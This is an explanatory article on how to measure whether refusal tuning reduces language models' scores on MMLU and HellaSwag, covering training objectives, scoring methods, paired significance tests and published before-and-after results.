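# Does safety training make language models less capable? MMLU and HellaSwag before and after refusal tuning

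## What is tested before and after refusal tuning?

Open-weight language models have trained parameters that anyone can download, test and train further. Before release, most developers train these models to decline harmful requests. This training, called refusal tuning whatever the method, changes the same parameters that hold the rest of what the model has learned, so it could also reduce the model's general ability. Researchers usually check for this by running the same test before and after the training. They often use two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers school, university and professional knowledge in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose which of four endings best continues a short passage.

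The difference between the scores before and after refusal tuning depends not only on the training but also on how the test program reads an answer and which model supplied the "before" score, which makes it harder to interpret.

### From raw text to refusals

A model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting base model continues text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions. Instruction tuning comes next. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and often continues with training on human preferences between answers. Refusal tuning is either a later stage or part of the data used in these stages.

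The training stages after pretraining use comparatively little computation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of work at 10^15 operations a second). Turning it into the instruction-following InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the preference stage. So nearly everything a model knows when it is tested on MMLU comes from pretraining. It is an open question how much of that knowledge a short later stage can damage or make harder to retrieve.

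Refusal data pair each prompt with either a single refusal or two responses, one preferred over the other. HH-RLHF is a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowd workers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model and saw two possible responses at each step. One prompt asks for the home address of a US senator. One response apologizes and declines to give it, while the other begins "Sure" and asks what the question is. For SFT, a developer would keep only the prompt and the refusal. For safety preference training, which is refusal tuning from pairs of answers, the developer keeps both responses and marks the refusal as preferred and the compliant response as rejected.

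In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their data in a similar way from 10,000 samples of another public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For each sample, they used a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini as both the SFT answer and the preferred answer in the preference pair, and the most unsafe answer in the original data as the rejected answer.

Public datasets, however, do not always label the refusal as the better response. HH-RLHF labels it as the worse one in the senator pair. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had a model judge the labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They found that 87.2% of the rejected answers in the part of HH-RLHF they used were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where "preferred" means only the safer of two answers, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. They kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. Anyone who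 trains on the raw pairs and then runs MMLU may be measuring the effect of something other than refusal.

### What the training rewards

SFT has the simpler objective. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, it minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the whole answer. Training raises the probability of each token in the target refusal and does not use harmful answers.

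Learning from pairs used to require more machinery: developers trained a separate reward model on the preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, tracks how far the log probability of each answer has moved since the start of training:

$$d_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad d_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

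The loss on one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\bigr)$$

and training minimizes its average over all the pairs.

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the refusal), and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy made before training starts. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

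This example uses one pair with invented log probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the value Kumar and colleagues use. The frozen copy gives the refusal a log probability of −20 and the harmful answer −15, so the harmful answer is much more likely. At the first step the model and its copy are identical, so $d_w$ and $d_l$ are both 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Some steps later, the refusal has risen by 6 to −14 and the harmful answer has fallen by 14 to −29. The difference between the two changes is 20. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 2, so $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, so the pair now changes the model less. With a larger $\beta$, this weight would have fallen sooner and the model would have stayed closer to its copy.

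Now suppose instead that the refusal had fallen from −20 to −24 and the harmful answer from −15 to −39. The changes are −4 and −24, so the gap is again 20 and the loss is the same, although the refusal has become less likely than it was at the start. The DPO loss depends only on how the two answers move relative to each other, and it doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. It also doesn't include any exam questions. The frozen copy restrains the model on the prompts and answers in the training pairs, and any change in performance on chemistry or commonsense questions is a side effect. Such changes are also a side effect in plain SFT, which has no exam questions in its loss and no frozen copy.

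Either objective can update every parameter or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, a layer with weight matrix $\theta_0$ produces $\theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x$ from the input $x$, and training changes only $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. After training, the developer can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ to $\theta_0$ and run the model with no extra computation. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports training 10,000 times fewer parameters for GPT-3. Kumar and colleagues train all their models this way. Training few parameters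 can still change behavior substantially, because the merged product alters the whole of $\theta_0$.

### The two tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) uses questions that people collected by hand from online practice material for exams such as the GRE and the US Medical Licensing Exam, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the test, which covers 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions each, or at least 5,700 in all. Every question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate of expert accuracy, partly an educated guess, is roughly 89.8%. A made-up example in this format is "Which organ produces insulin? (A) the liver, (B) the pancreas, (C) the spleen, (D) the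 kidney."

Some researchers run only part of MMLU. *Increasing Probability Mass* used the first 20 questions in each subject, 1,140 in total, which saves time but increases statistical error.

HellaSwag followed SWAG, an older test that had become too easy for models. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tested whether models could continue a description of an everyday event, a task on which people scored 88%. Within months, the language model BERT came close to human level. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made the wrong endings harder to spot. A machine wrote many candidates, and over repeated rounds a series of classifiers selected the ones that models could not tell from real endings. People still scored above 95%, while the best models of 2019 scored below 48%. Random guessing yields 25%.

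Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of HellaSwag with 10,042 items. In one item, a passage about wakeboarding describes a man and a woman doing acrobatic jumps on water skis, an empty boat on the river, and men who jump and turn. The candidate endings include someone surfing on the boat's waves, the skiers falling on a rock surface, and more people taking off their clothes and doing half jumps in the river. The filtering is designed to select wrong endings that, like the ones here, are on topic and nearly grammatical.

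### Two ways to score an answer

A test program can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. For the insulin question, it gives the model the question and the four options, followed by a cue such as "Answer:", and reads the probability of each option's letter as the next token. The most likely letter counts as the model's answer.

Suppose that B is the correct answer to a question, and that before refusal tuning the model gives B a probability of 0.70, C 0.10, and A and D 0.05 each, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Suppose the tuning then goes badly wrong, and the model gives 0.90 to the word that opens an apology, 0.07 to B and 0.01 to each other letter. In conversation, a user would now get a refusal about nine times in ten. The test program compares only the four letters, so it still picks B and marks the item correct. Because a refusal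 cannot appear in this kind of test, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) can grow without lowering the score. Only a change in the ranking of the four letters can lower it.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and search the text for a letter. A refusal then counts as wrong, and so does a hedged answer that never settles on an option. A model that has learned to refuse anything about pathogens may refuse an exam question about viruses and lose the mark, even though it could have answered correctly. Sun and colleagues appear to score this way, since they mention generating answers at each model's default temperature (the setting that controls randomness).

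The two methods are therefore most useful together. A drop only in the score for written answers suggests refusals or a change in style. Neither can explain a drop in the score based on letter probabilities. The simplest explanation for that is lost knowledge, although a model can also become worse at the question-and-letter format. Readers can't tell these causes apart if an MMLU score is published without its scoring method.

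HellaSwag is nearly always scored by probability. The program attaches each whole-phrase ending to the passage and adds up the log probabilities of the ending's tokens. Every further token makes the sum more negative, which puts long endings at a disadvantage. In an example from Zellers and Holtzman's paper, a woman sits down at a piano, and the sensible ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys. Suppose this ending has eight tokens and a log probability of −12, while a silly one has three tokens and a log probability of −9. Under raw accuracy, the silly ending is chosen because its sum is higher. Length-normalized accuracy first divides each sum by the length of the ending, in tokens or in characters. Per token, the scores are −1.5 for the sensible ending and −3 for the silly one, so the sensible ending is chosen.

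Ouyang and colleagues normalize each answer's log probability by its number of tokens. Their appendix describes choosing the "lowest" average log probability, which must be a slip for "highest". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, instead divided the probability of an answer given the question by its probability without the question. They found that the choice made a significant difference on their own comparison tests, where answers varied a lot in length. HellaSwag has no single correct scoring method, but comparing a raw score from before training with a normalized score from after it will show a change that the training did not cause.

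### Where the "alignment tax" comes from

The usual name for the loss is the alignment tax; some papers call it the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as the difference between two scores, which in plainer notation than theirs is

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

where $S_{\text{before}}$ is the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training and $S_{\text{after}}$ its score on the same tests afterwards. A positive number is a loss and a negative one a gain. In one of their experiments SFT on refusals took the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.5% to 72.0% on MMLU, a tax of 1.5 points, where a point is one percentage point of accuracy. The word can also have a wider sense. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) counts extra development work and delayed release as taxes too. MMLU and HellaSwag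 bear only on performance.

The concern that aligned models might be less capable than raw ones predates refusal tuning as developers now practice it. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic raised it in 2021 and tested it on two very light interventions. One was a long prompt of 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The other, context distillation, trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. None of the sample conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt hurt small models and helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which is why the paper discusses the subject under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both interventions lowered scores slightly at every model size. But the formatting of the Lambada questions changed the score much more than the prompt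 did, so a small drop between two runs with different formatting is weak evidence of an alignment tax. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might well reduce performance more.

For InstructGPT, a stronger intervention, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, trained a reward model on human rankings, and then optimized against that reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. Scores fell on HellaSwag, on the reading tests DROP and SQuADv2, and on French-to-English translation, so they tried a variant of PPO that mixed in updates on pretraining text. The table gives their zero-shot results (no worked examples in the prompt) for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

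| Model | HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | DROP (F1) | SQuADv2 (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78.1 | 27.5 | 64.3 | 38.9 |
| After SFT | 75.3 | 15.8 | 57.7 | 36.9 |
| After PPO | 74.3 | 13.1 | 43.7 | 24.2 |
| After PPO with pretraining data | 80.7 | 15.2 | 59.9 | 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure how much the words of a written answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Mixing in pretraining data brought the HellaSwag score back above its starting level and recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, but very little of the loss on DROP.

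HellaSwag is the only one of the four tests scored by comparing probabilities. On the other three the model had to write its answer, and some of the decline in scores probably came from the form of the answers. A model that answers in full sentences will overlap less with a two-word reference answer, even if it understands the passage as well as before. On DROP, SFT alone lowered the score by nearly 12 points, but when the prompt included four further passages with their questions to show what an answer should look like, the SFT model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. Answer form does not explain the whole decline, because after PPO the DROP score stayed at 27.8 even with the examples.

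Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, let the model comply with harmful requests and left refusal to later work, so their results are not evidence about refusals. The alignment tax they measured is the performance a model from 2020 lost when it was trained to follow instructions. Later work has kept the term, the before-and-after method and the concern that a high tax would tempt people to use the unaligned model instead.

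### Which model counts as "before"

In the InstructGPT results, the measured change also depends on which model counts as "before". With worked examples in the prompt, HellaSwag accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-3, 74.1% after SFT and 75.9% after PPO. Accuracy therefore fell 3.2 points from the pretrained model to the final one, but rose 1.8 points during PPO, which started from the SFT model.

There are three possible "before" models for measuring the effect of refusal tuning on open-weight models. A comparison with the pretrained model also attributes the effects of instruction tuning, good or bad, to refusal tuning. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model, but their experiments start from released instruction-tuned models and measure the change from there, which isolates the effect of the training they added. However, a released model has usually had some refusal training already,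 so its "before" score may already reflect part of the loss in capability, and the comparison would miss that part. When Kumar and colleagues applied their training to the original releases of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, they found little left to improve, since these models already refused almost every harmful request in their tests.

For their main experiments they therefore used abliterated models, which are released models from which someone has removed the trained refusal. Before any new training, these models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts. An abliterated model must learn refusal almost from scratch but can still follow instructions, which makes it a useful starting point for measuring how refusal tuning affects capability. However, removing refusal may also have changed the model's general ability. If the removal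 lowered MMLU by a point and refusal tuning then raised it by a point, the tax would be −1 against the abliterated model and zero against the original release.

Kumar and colleagues report MMLU and HellaSwag scores for models trained with ordinary DPO and with their own version of it, which presents easier pairs first, but not for the abliterated models before training. Their results therefore show which method leaves a model with the higher score, but not whether either method lowered the scores.

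## How large a change in score is more than noise?

Even when both scores come from the right pair of models, a gap of half a point to a point can arise by chance. Because a test has a limited number of questions, a different but equally good set would give somewhat different scores. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same refusal data produce slightly different models. Test settings and faulty questions can shift a score too, without any change in what the model knows.

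### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. What matters is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, $p$, and the score is an estimate of it. Each answer scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so a single answer has a variance of $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

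$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 70% on the 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 14{,}042} \approx 0.0039$, or 0.39 points. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, which gives the last column of the table.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
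|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full | 14,042 | 70% | 0.39 | ±0.8 |
| MMLU, subset | 1,400 | 70% | 1.2 | ±2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 64% | 0.48 | ±0.9 |

The standard error of a score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so a score from a tenth of MMLU has about three times the standard error of a score from the full test.

The formula assumes the questions are independent. On DROP, the reading test from the InstructGPT results, many questions share a passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. MMLU questions from the same exam or textbook may also be related. If so, the figures above are somewhat too small.

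When a model writes out its answers, its score can vary between runs because it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller recommends reading the answer probabilities directly where possible, and otherwise having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the behavior being tested and can increase the error.

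### Comparing the two models question by question

Both models answer the same 14,042 questions, and a model usually gives the same answer to most of them before and after tuning. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of that effect drops out of the difference. The standard error of the difference is therefore smaller than it would be if each model had answered its own random set of 14,042 questions. In that case the variances of the two scores would add, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.39^2 + 0.39^2} \approx 0.55$ points.

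Suppose that refusal tuning turns 700 right MMLU answers wrong and 560 wrong answers right:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9,129 | 700 | 9,829 |
| Wrong before | 560 | 3,653 | 4,213 |
| Total | 9,689 | 4,353 | 14,042 |

Accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.0%. To get the paired standard error, give each question a loss of 1 if its answer turned wrong, −1 if it turned right and 0 if nothing changed. With $b = 700$ and $c = 560$, the average loss is $d = (b-c)/n \approx 0.010$, and

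$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0897 - 0.0001}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.0025$$

The loss is therefore 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.25, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The unpaired standard error of 0.55 would give an interval from −0.1 to 2.1, which includes zero, so an unpaired test would not show a clear loss.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that flipped. If the training had no net effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of getting 700 or more heads in 1,260 tosses is less than 1 in 10,000. The other 12,782 questions carry no information about whether the model got worse. Kübler and colleagues developed the test for quantized models, which store their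 numbers at lower precision to save memory. In one of their examples, a drop of 0.79% was far too large to attribute to chance.

A paired test needs the result for every question, so a reader who has only two published scores must estimate the flip rate. The best available guide again comes from compressed models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of flipped answers was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.5% on HellaSwag. At those rates, the paired standard error for a full run is about 0.32 points on MMLU and 0.21 on HellaSwag, so a loss would have to exceed roughly 0.6 points on MMLU or 0.4 on HellaSwag to be distinguishable from noise.

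Refusal tuning may flip more or fewer answers than compression, and the rate also depends on the model. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for training runs of a model with only 410 million parameters, with more variation on HellaSwag questions than on MMLU. That model was close to guessing on MMLU, and its scores for the different HellaSwag endings were nearly equal.

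### Showing that nothing was lost

Refusal tuning may have lowered a score even when a test finds no significant drop. With 1,400 MMLU questions, 14% of which flip between right and wrong, the paired standard error is 1.0 point, so a test would often miss a real loss of 1.5 points. To claim that refusal tuning is harmless, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and show that the change lies within it. This is usually done by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fits within the margin.

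Singh calculates how many questions this takes. For a flip rate $f$ and a margin $m$, and assuming that the true change is zero, an 80% chance of success requires

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{f}}{m}\right)^2$$

For MMLU with a 14% flip rate, that means 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1 point. By the same formula, the smallest margin a full run can support is about 0.8 points for MMLU and 0.5 for HellaSwag at Singh's median flip rates. Showing that refusal tuning lowers MMLU scores by less than half a point would take more questions than the test has. Singh also checked 16 published claims that compression does no harm and found that none had a margin set in advance.

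Two models with identical scores can still differ on many questions. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as its original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

It is not obvious why flips should cancel so neatly, because, as *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only a one in three chance of becoming right. Near-ties are a likely explanation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options mostly flips answers on questions where the model's top two options were almost equally probable. If one of the two is the right answer, a small disturbance can push the model either way. So when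 700 answers become wrong, the model hasn't necessarily forgotten 700 facts, because many of those answers may have been close to coin tosses before the training.

### One training run or several

The paired test assesses one trained model, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to release it. A researcher who says that a training method lowers MMLU scores also needs to know whether another run with a different seed would do the same. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training data and the starting values of the LoRA matrices.

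Training runs with different random seeds can have similar scores and still disagree on individual questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. On the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. Some of the answers that change after refusal tuning would therefore have changed with any training of similar strength.

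How much whole scores vary differs widely between experiments, none of which involved refusal tuning:

- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.15 points on MMLU over three runs of Qwen3-8B.
- *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports 0.8 points on both MMLU and HellaSwag over three runs of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures fell to 0.1 and 0.5.
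- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model with LoRA to reason in Greek. On a Greek test with 1,000 written answers, three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

In the Greek experiment, one run in three went badly. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per method to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference. They had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences before they ran this check. MMLU scored by letter probabilities is probably much steadier, since part of the collapse came from the model failing to write answers in the requested format.

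Three tuning runs with different seeds can be enough to confirm a large loss. The model before tuning is a single fixed set of weights, so only the scores after tuning vary between seeds. With three runs, the 95% interval for their average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of it. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points, the interval is ±0.4, and a one-point loss is larger than the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, the interval is ±2.0, and the same loss could be noise.

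Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. An observed standard deviation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from 0.08 to 0.94, even if the scores follow a normal distribution. And if one run in ten fails badly, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will be a failed run.

Running more seeds doesn't reduce the noise from having a limited number of questions, because every run answers the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models that never vary their answers get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test gives the same gap every time, but the order could easily reverse with another 100 questions.

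On HellaSwag, the choice of questions seems to matter more than the seed. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed. The models' HellaSwag scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with a 95% margin of 0.93 points for question sampling. These were complete pretraining runs, so the 0.21 figure may not apply to refusal tuning. A study of a training method needs several seeds and a paired comparison for each.

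### How much the test settings matter

Some evaluation settings change scores by far more than any of the losses discussed so far. Madaan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the MMLU questions in two formats. It scored 78.7% when the prompt listed the four options and the model chose a letter, and 60.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer texts, as in HellaSwag. The rule for extracting answers from written text can have an even larger effect. Singh changed only this rule on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the score for the same written answers rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

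The order of the answer options also affects scores. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the answer texts among the letters A to D and counted how often a model was right both before and after the shuffle. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 66.4% of the original questions right but only 58.0% right in both orders. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the figures were 51.7% and 38.0%. The second measure is harder than ordinary accuracy because the model must be right twice, so random guessing would score about 6% on it rather than 25%. Still, the results show that roughly one in eight of the Llama model's correct answers depended on the position of the right option.

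Using the same settings for both models removes most of this, but a setting can also affect one model more than the other. In the InstructGPT results, supervised fine-tuning lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.8 points without worked examples in the prompt and by 5.0 points with them. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, could also affect the two models differently, since Askell and colleagues' long prompt affected small and large models differently.

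The chat template, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, is especially important for refusal tuning. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying it lowered accuracy on all six models in the study, usually substantially. Developers normally train refusals with the template in place, so the trained behavior may appear mostly when it is used. Testing without it could therefore miss a loss that users would notice. If only the tuned model is tested with the template, its score could fall even though the tuning did no harm. Testing both models with and without the template avoids both errors.

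### Faulty questions

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions are unclear, some have several correct options or none, and some have the wrong answer in the key. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, and a third had the wrong answer in the key.

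Most of these errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison because both models are scored against the same flawed answer key. They still tend to make losses look slightly smaller. When the key is wrong, a model gets no credit for knowing the right answer, so its score doesn't fall if it forgets that answer. If 6.5% of the questions cannot register a loss, a true loss of 1.0 point on the sound questions shows up as about 0.94. Questions with two defensible answers mainly add flips between right and wrong in both directions, which widens the margin of error.

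Wrong answer keys could also make a score fall without any loss of real knowledge. In law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which suggests that they had memorized the key. If refusal tuning disturbed that memory, the score would fall. The effect on the total would be small, but it could be larger in single subjects. Virology is an obvious place to look for damage from training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but more than half of its checked questions are unreliable.

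A deeper problem with HellaSwag is that models can often pick the right ending without reading the passage. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the passages and found that about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models they compared got 18% of the questions right this way. An AI model also labeled the whole set, with human checks on a sample. It flagged wholly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the questions, more than one correct ending in 8.0%, and a wrong answer key in 1.1%.

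HellaSwag scores can hide a real loss of common sense, because models can answer many of the questions without reading the passage. Chizhov and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored about 84% when given the passages and 62% without them. A model that could no longer connect an ending with its passage at all would therefore fall by about 22 points and still score far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score would understate smaller losses in a similar way. A steady HellaSwag score is good evidence that a model can still tell fluent, sensible text from bad text, but weaker evidence that it has kept its common sense.

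A drop in HellaSwag score could also come from answer length. Llama 3.2 1B was correct 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not, so it is biased toward long endings even after the program averages over tokens. Refusals are often short and formulaic. If training on them changed the model's length bias, its HellaSwag score could rise or fall without any change in its common sense. Comparing the score change on questions with long correct endings to the change on those with short ones would reveal this.

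### What a sound test reports

- The exact "before" model, and its score from the same test program as the "after" score.
- The chat template, system prompt, worked examples, option order and scoring method.
- The number of questions, and how many answers turned wrong and how many turned right.
- The net change with its paired standard error.
- For a claim of no loss, the largest loss that would count as negligible, chosen before the test.
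- The score from every training run, including failed ones.
- Both models' answers to every question, so that others can repeat the comparison without the faulty ones.

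## How much do MMLU and HellaSwag change in published tests?

In published results, refusal tuning lowers MMLU scores by at most about four points, and sometimes by no measurable amount. HellaSwag scores usually change less. But only some of the studies tested one model before and after tuning. Others compared a weaker form of safety training with a stronger one, and some used other tests of general ability.

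### A four-point loss on MMLU

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to refuse requests the way a crisis counselor would. Their prompts concern suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each refusal suggests a calming or self-help step, points to a helpline and ends with a few words of support.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 7,019 prompts. They wrote only 14 responses by hand and matched them to prompts by topic, so each response appears about 500 times on average. Training went through the data five times in batches of four, for about 8,800 updates. Qwen3.5 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, write suitable reasoning for each refusal. The tuned model learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the refusal.

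The adapter was a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible. It has 8,192 trainable numbers for a square matrix with 4,096 rows. A low rank doesn't guarantee a small change, because standard LoRA multiplies the product of the adapter's two matrices by a constant divided by the rank. That factor is 32 with the settings Barmina and colleagues used and 2 with those Kumar and colleagues used.

Barmina and colleagues tested the tuned model without a system prompt and the original model with three settings. The table gives accuracy in percent, with their reported standard errors.

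| Model | System prompt | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 84.43 ± 0.29 | 63.77 ± 0.48 |
| Tuned | none | 80.20 ± 0.32 | 64.05 ± 0.48 |
| Original | one sentence | 84.53 ± 0.29 | 62.08 ± 0.48 |
| Original | long safety prompt | 85.05 ± 0.29 | 57.11 ± 0.50 |

Tuning lowered MMLU by 4.23 points. If we cautiously treat the two scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.43 points and a 95% interval from 3.4 to 5.1 points. The random choice of questions cannot explain a loss this large. The tuned model answered about 590 fewer of the 14,042 questions correctly, and its share of wrong answers rose by more than a quarter, from 15.6% to 19.8%, though Barmina and colleagues call the decrease in score slight.

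HellaSwag rose by 0.28 points with a standard error of 0.68, which is no sign of a real change. A paired test would have a standard error of about 0.21 at Singh's median flip rate, still too large to distinguish the rise from noise. The paper's text gives the increase as 3 percentage points, which must be a mistake for 0.3.

The result comes from a single training run. Another seed would probably not erase a four-point loss, since MMLU scores in Kumar and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points between seeds. It is less certain that learning to refuse caused the whole loss, because the model also learned to imitate another model's reasoning and was trained on the same 14 answers thousands of times. To separate these effects, a researcher could train a second copy on an equally repetitive set of harmless questions, with reasoning from the same source.

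Despite the loss, the tuned model did not become safer on every test. Barmina and colleagues tested it on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, excluding 37 prompts that also appeared in the training data. The share of requests the model complied with fell from 17.1% to zero. But on 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, refusals fell from 59.0% to 17.0%. These prompts are worded much like harmless ones, and the researchers think the tuned model treated many of them as outside the topics it had learned to refuse.

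### A safety prompt without any training

The long safety prompt put the same four-part refusal style into written instructions, along with helplines and strategies for each topic. Compared with the one-sentence prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.97 points, with a standard error of 0.69. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so the model cannot have lost any common sense. The MMLU score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The prompt preserved performance on MMLU but not on HellaSwag, although the paper's abstract says it preserved performance on tasks that don't involve refusal.

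HellaSwag's scoring probably explains the difference, because the probability of each ending depends on all the text before it. With the long prompt, that text is pages of advice on suicide and violence, followed by a description of someone washing a car or playing the piano. The advice may shift the probabilities of ordinary words enough to change which ending scores highest. On MMLU, the prompt lists all four options and the model only has to pick a letter, so the rest of the prompt matters less.

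The scoring rule may also affect the result. The original model's 63.8% is low for its size, since Chizhov and colleagues found that the older Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored about 84%. This suggests that Barmina and colleagues report raw accuracy, which isn't adjusted for the length of each ending. The prompt could affect length-normalized accuracy differently.

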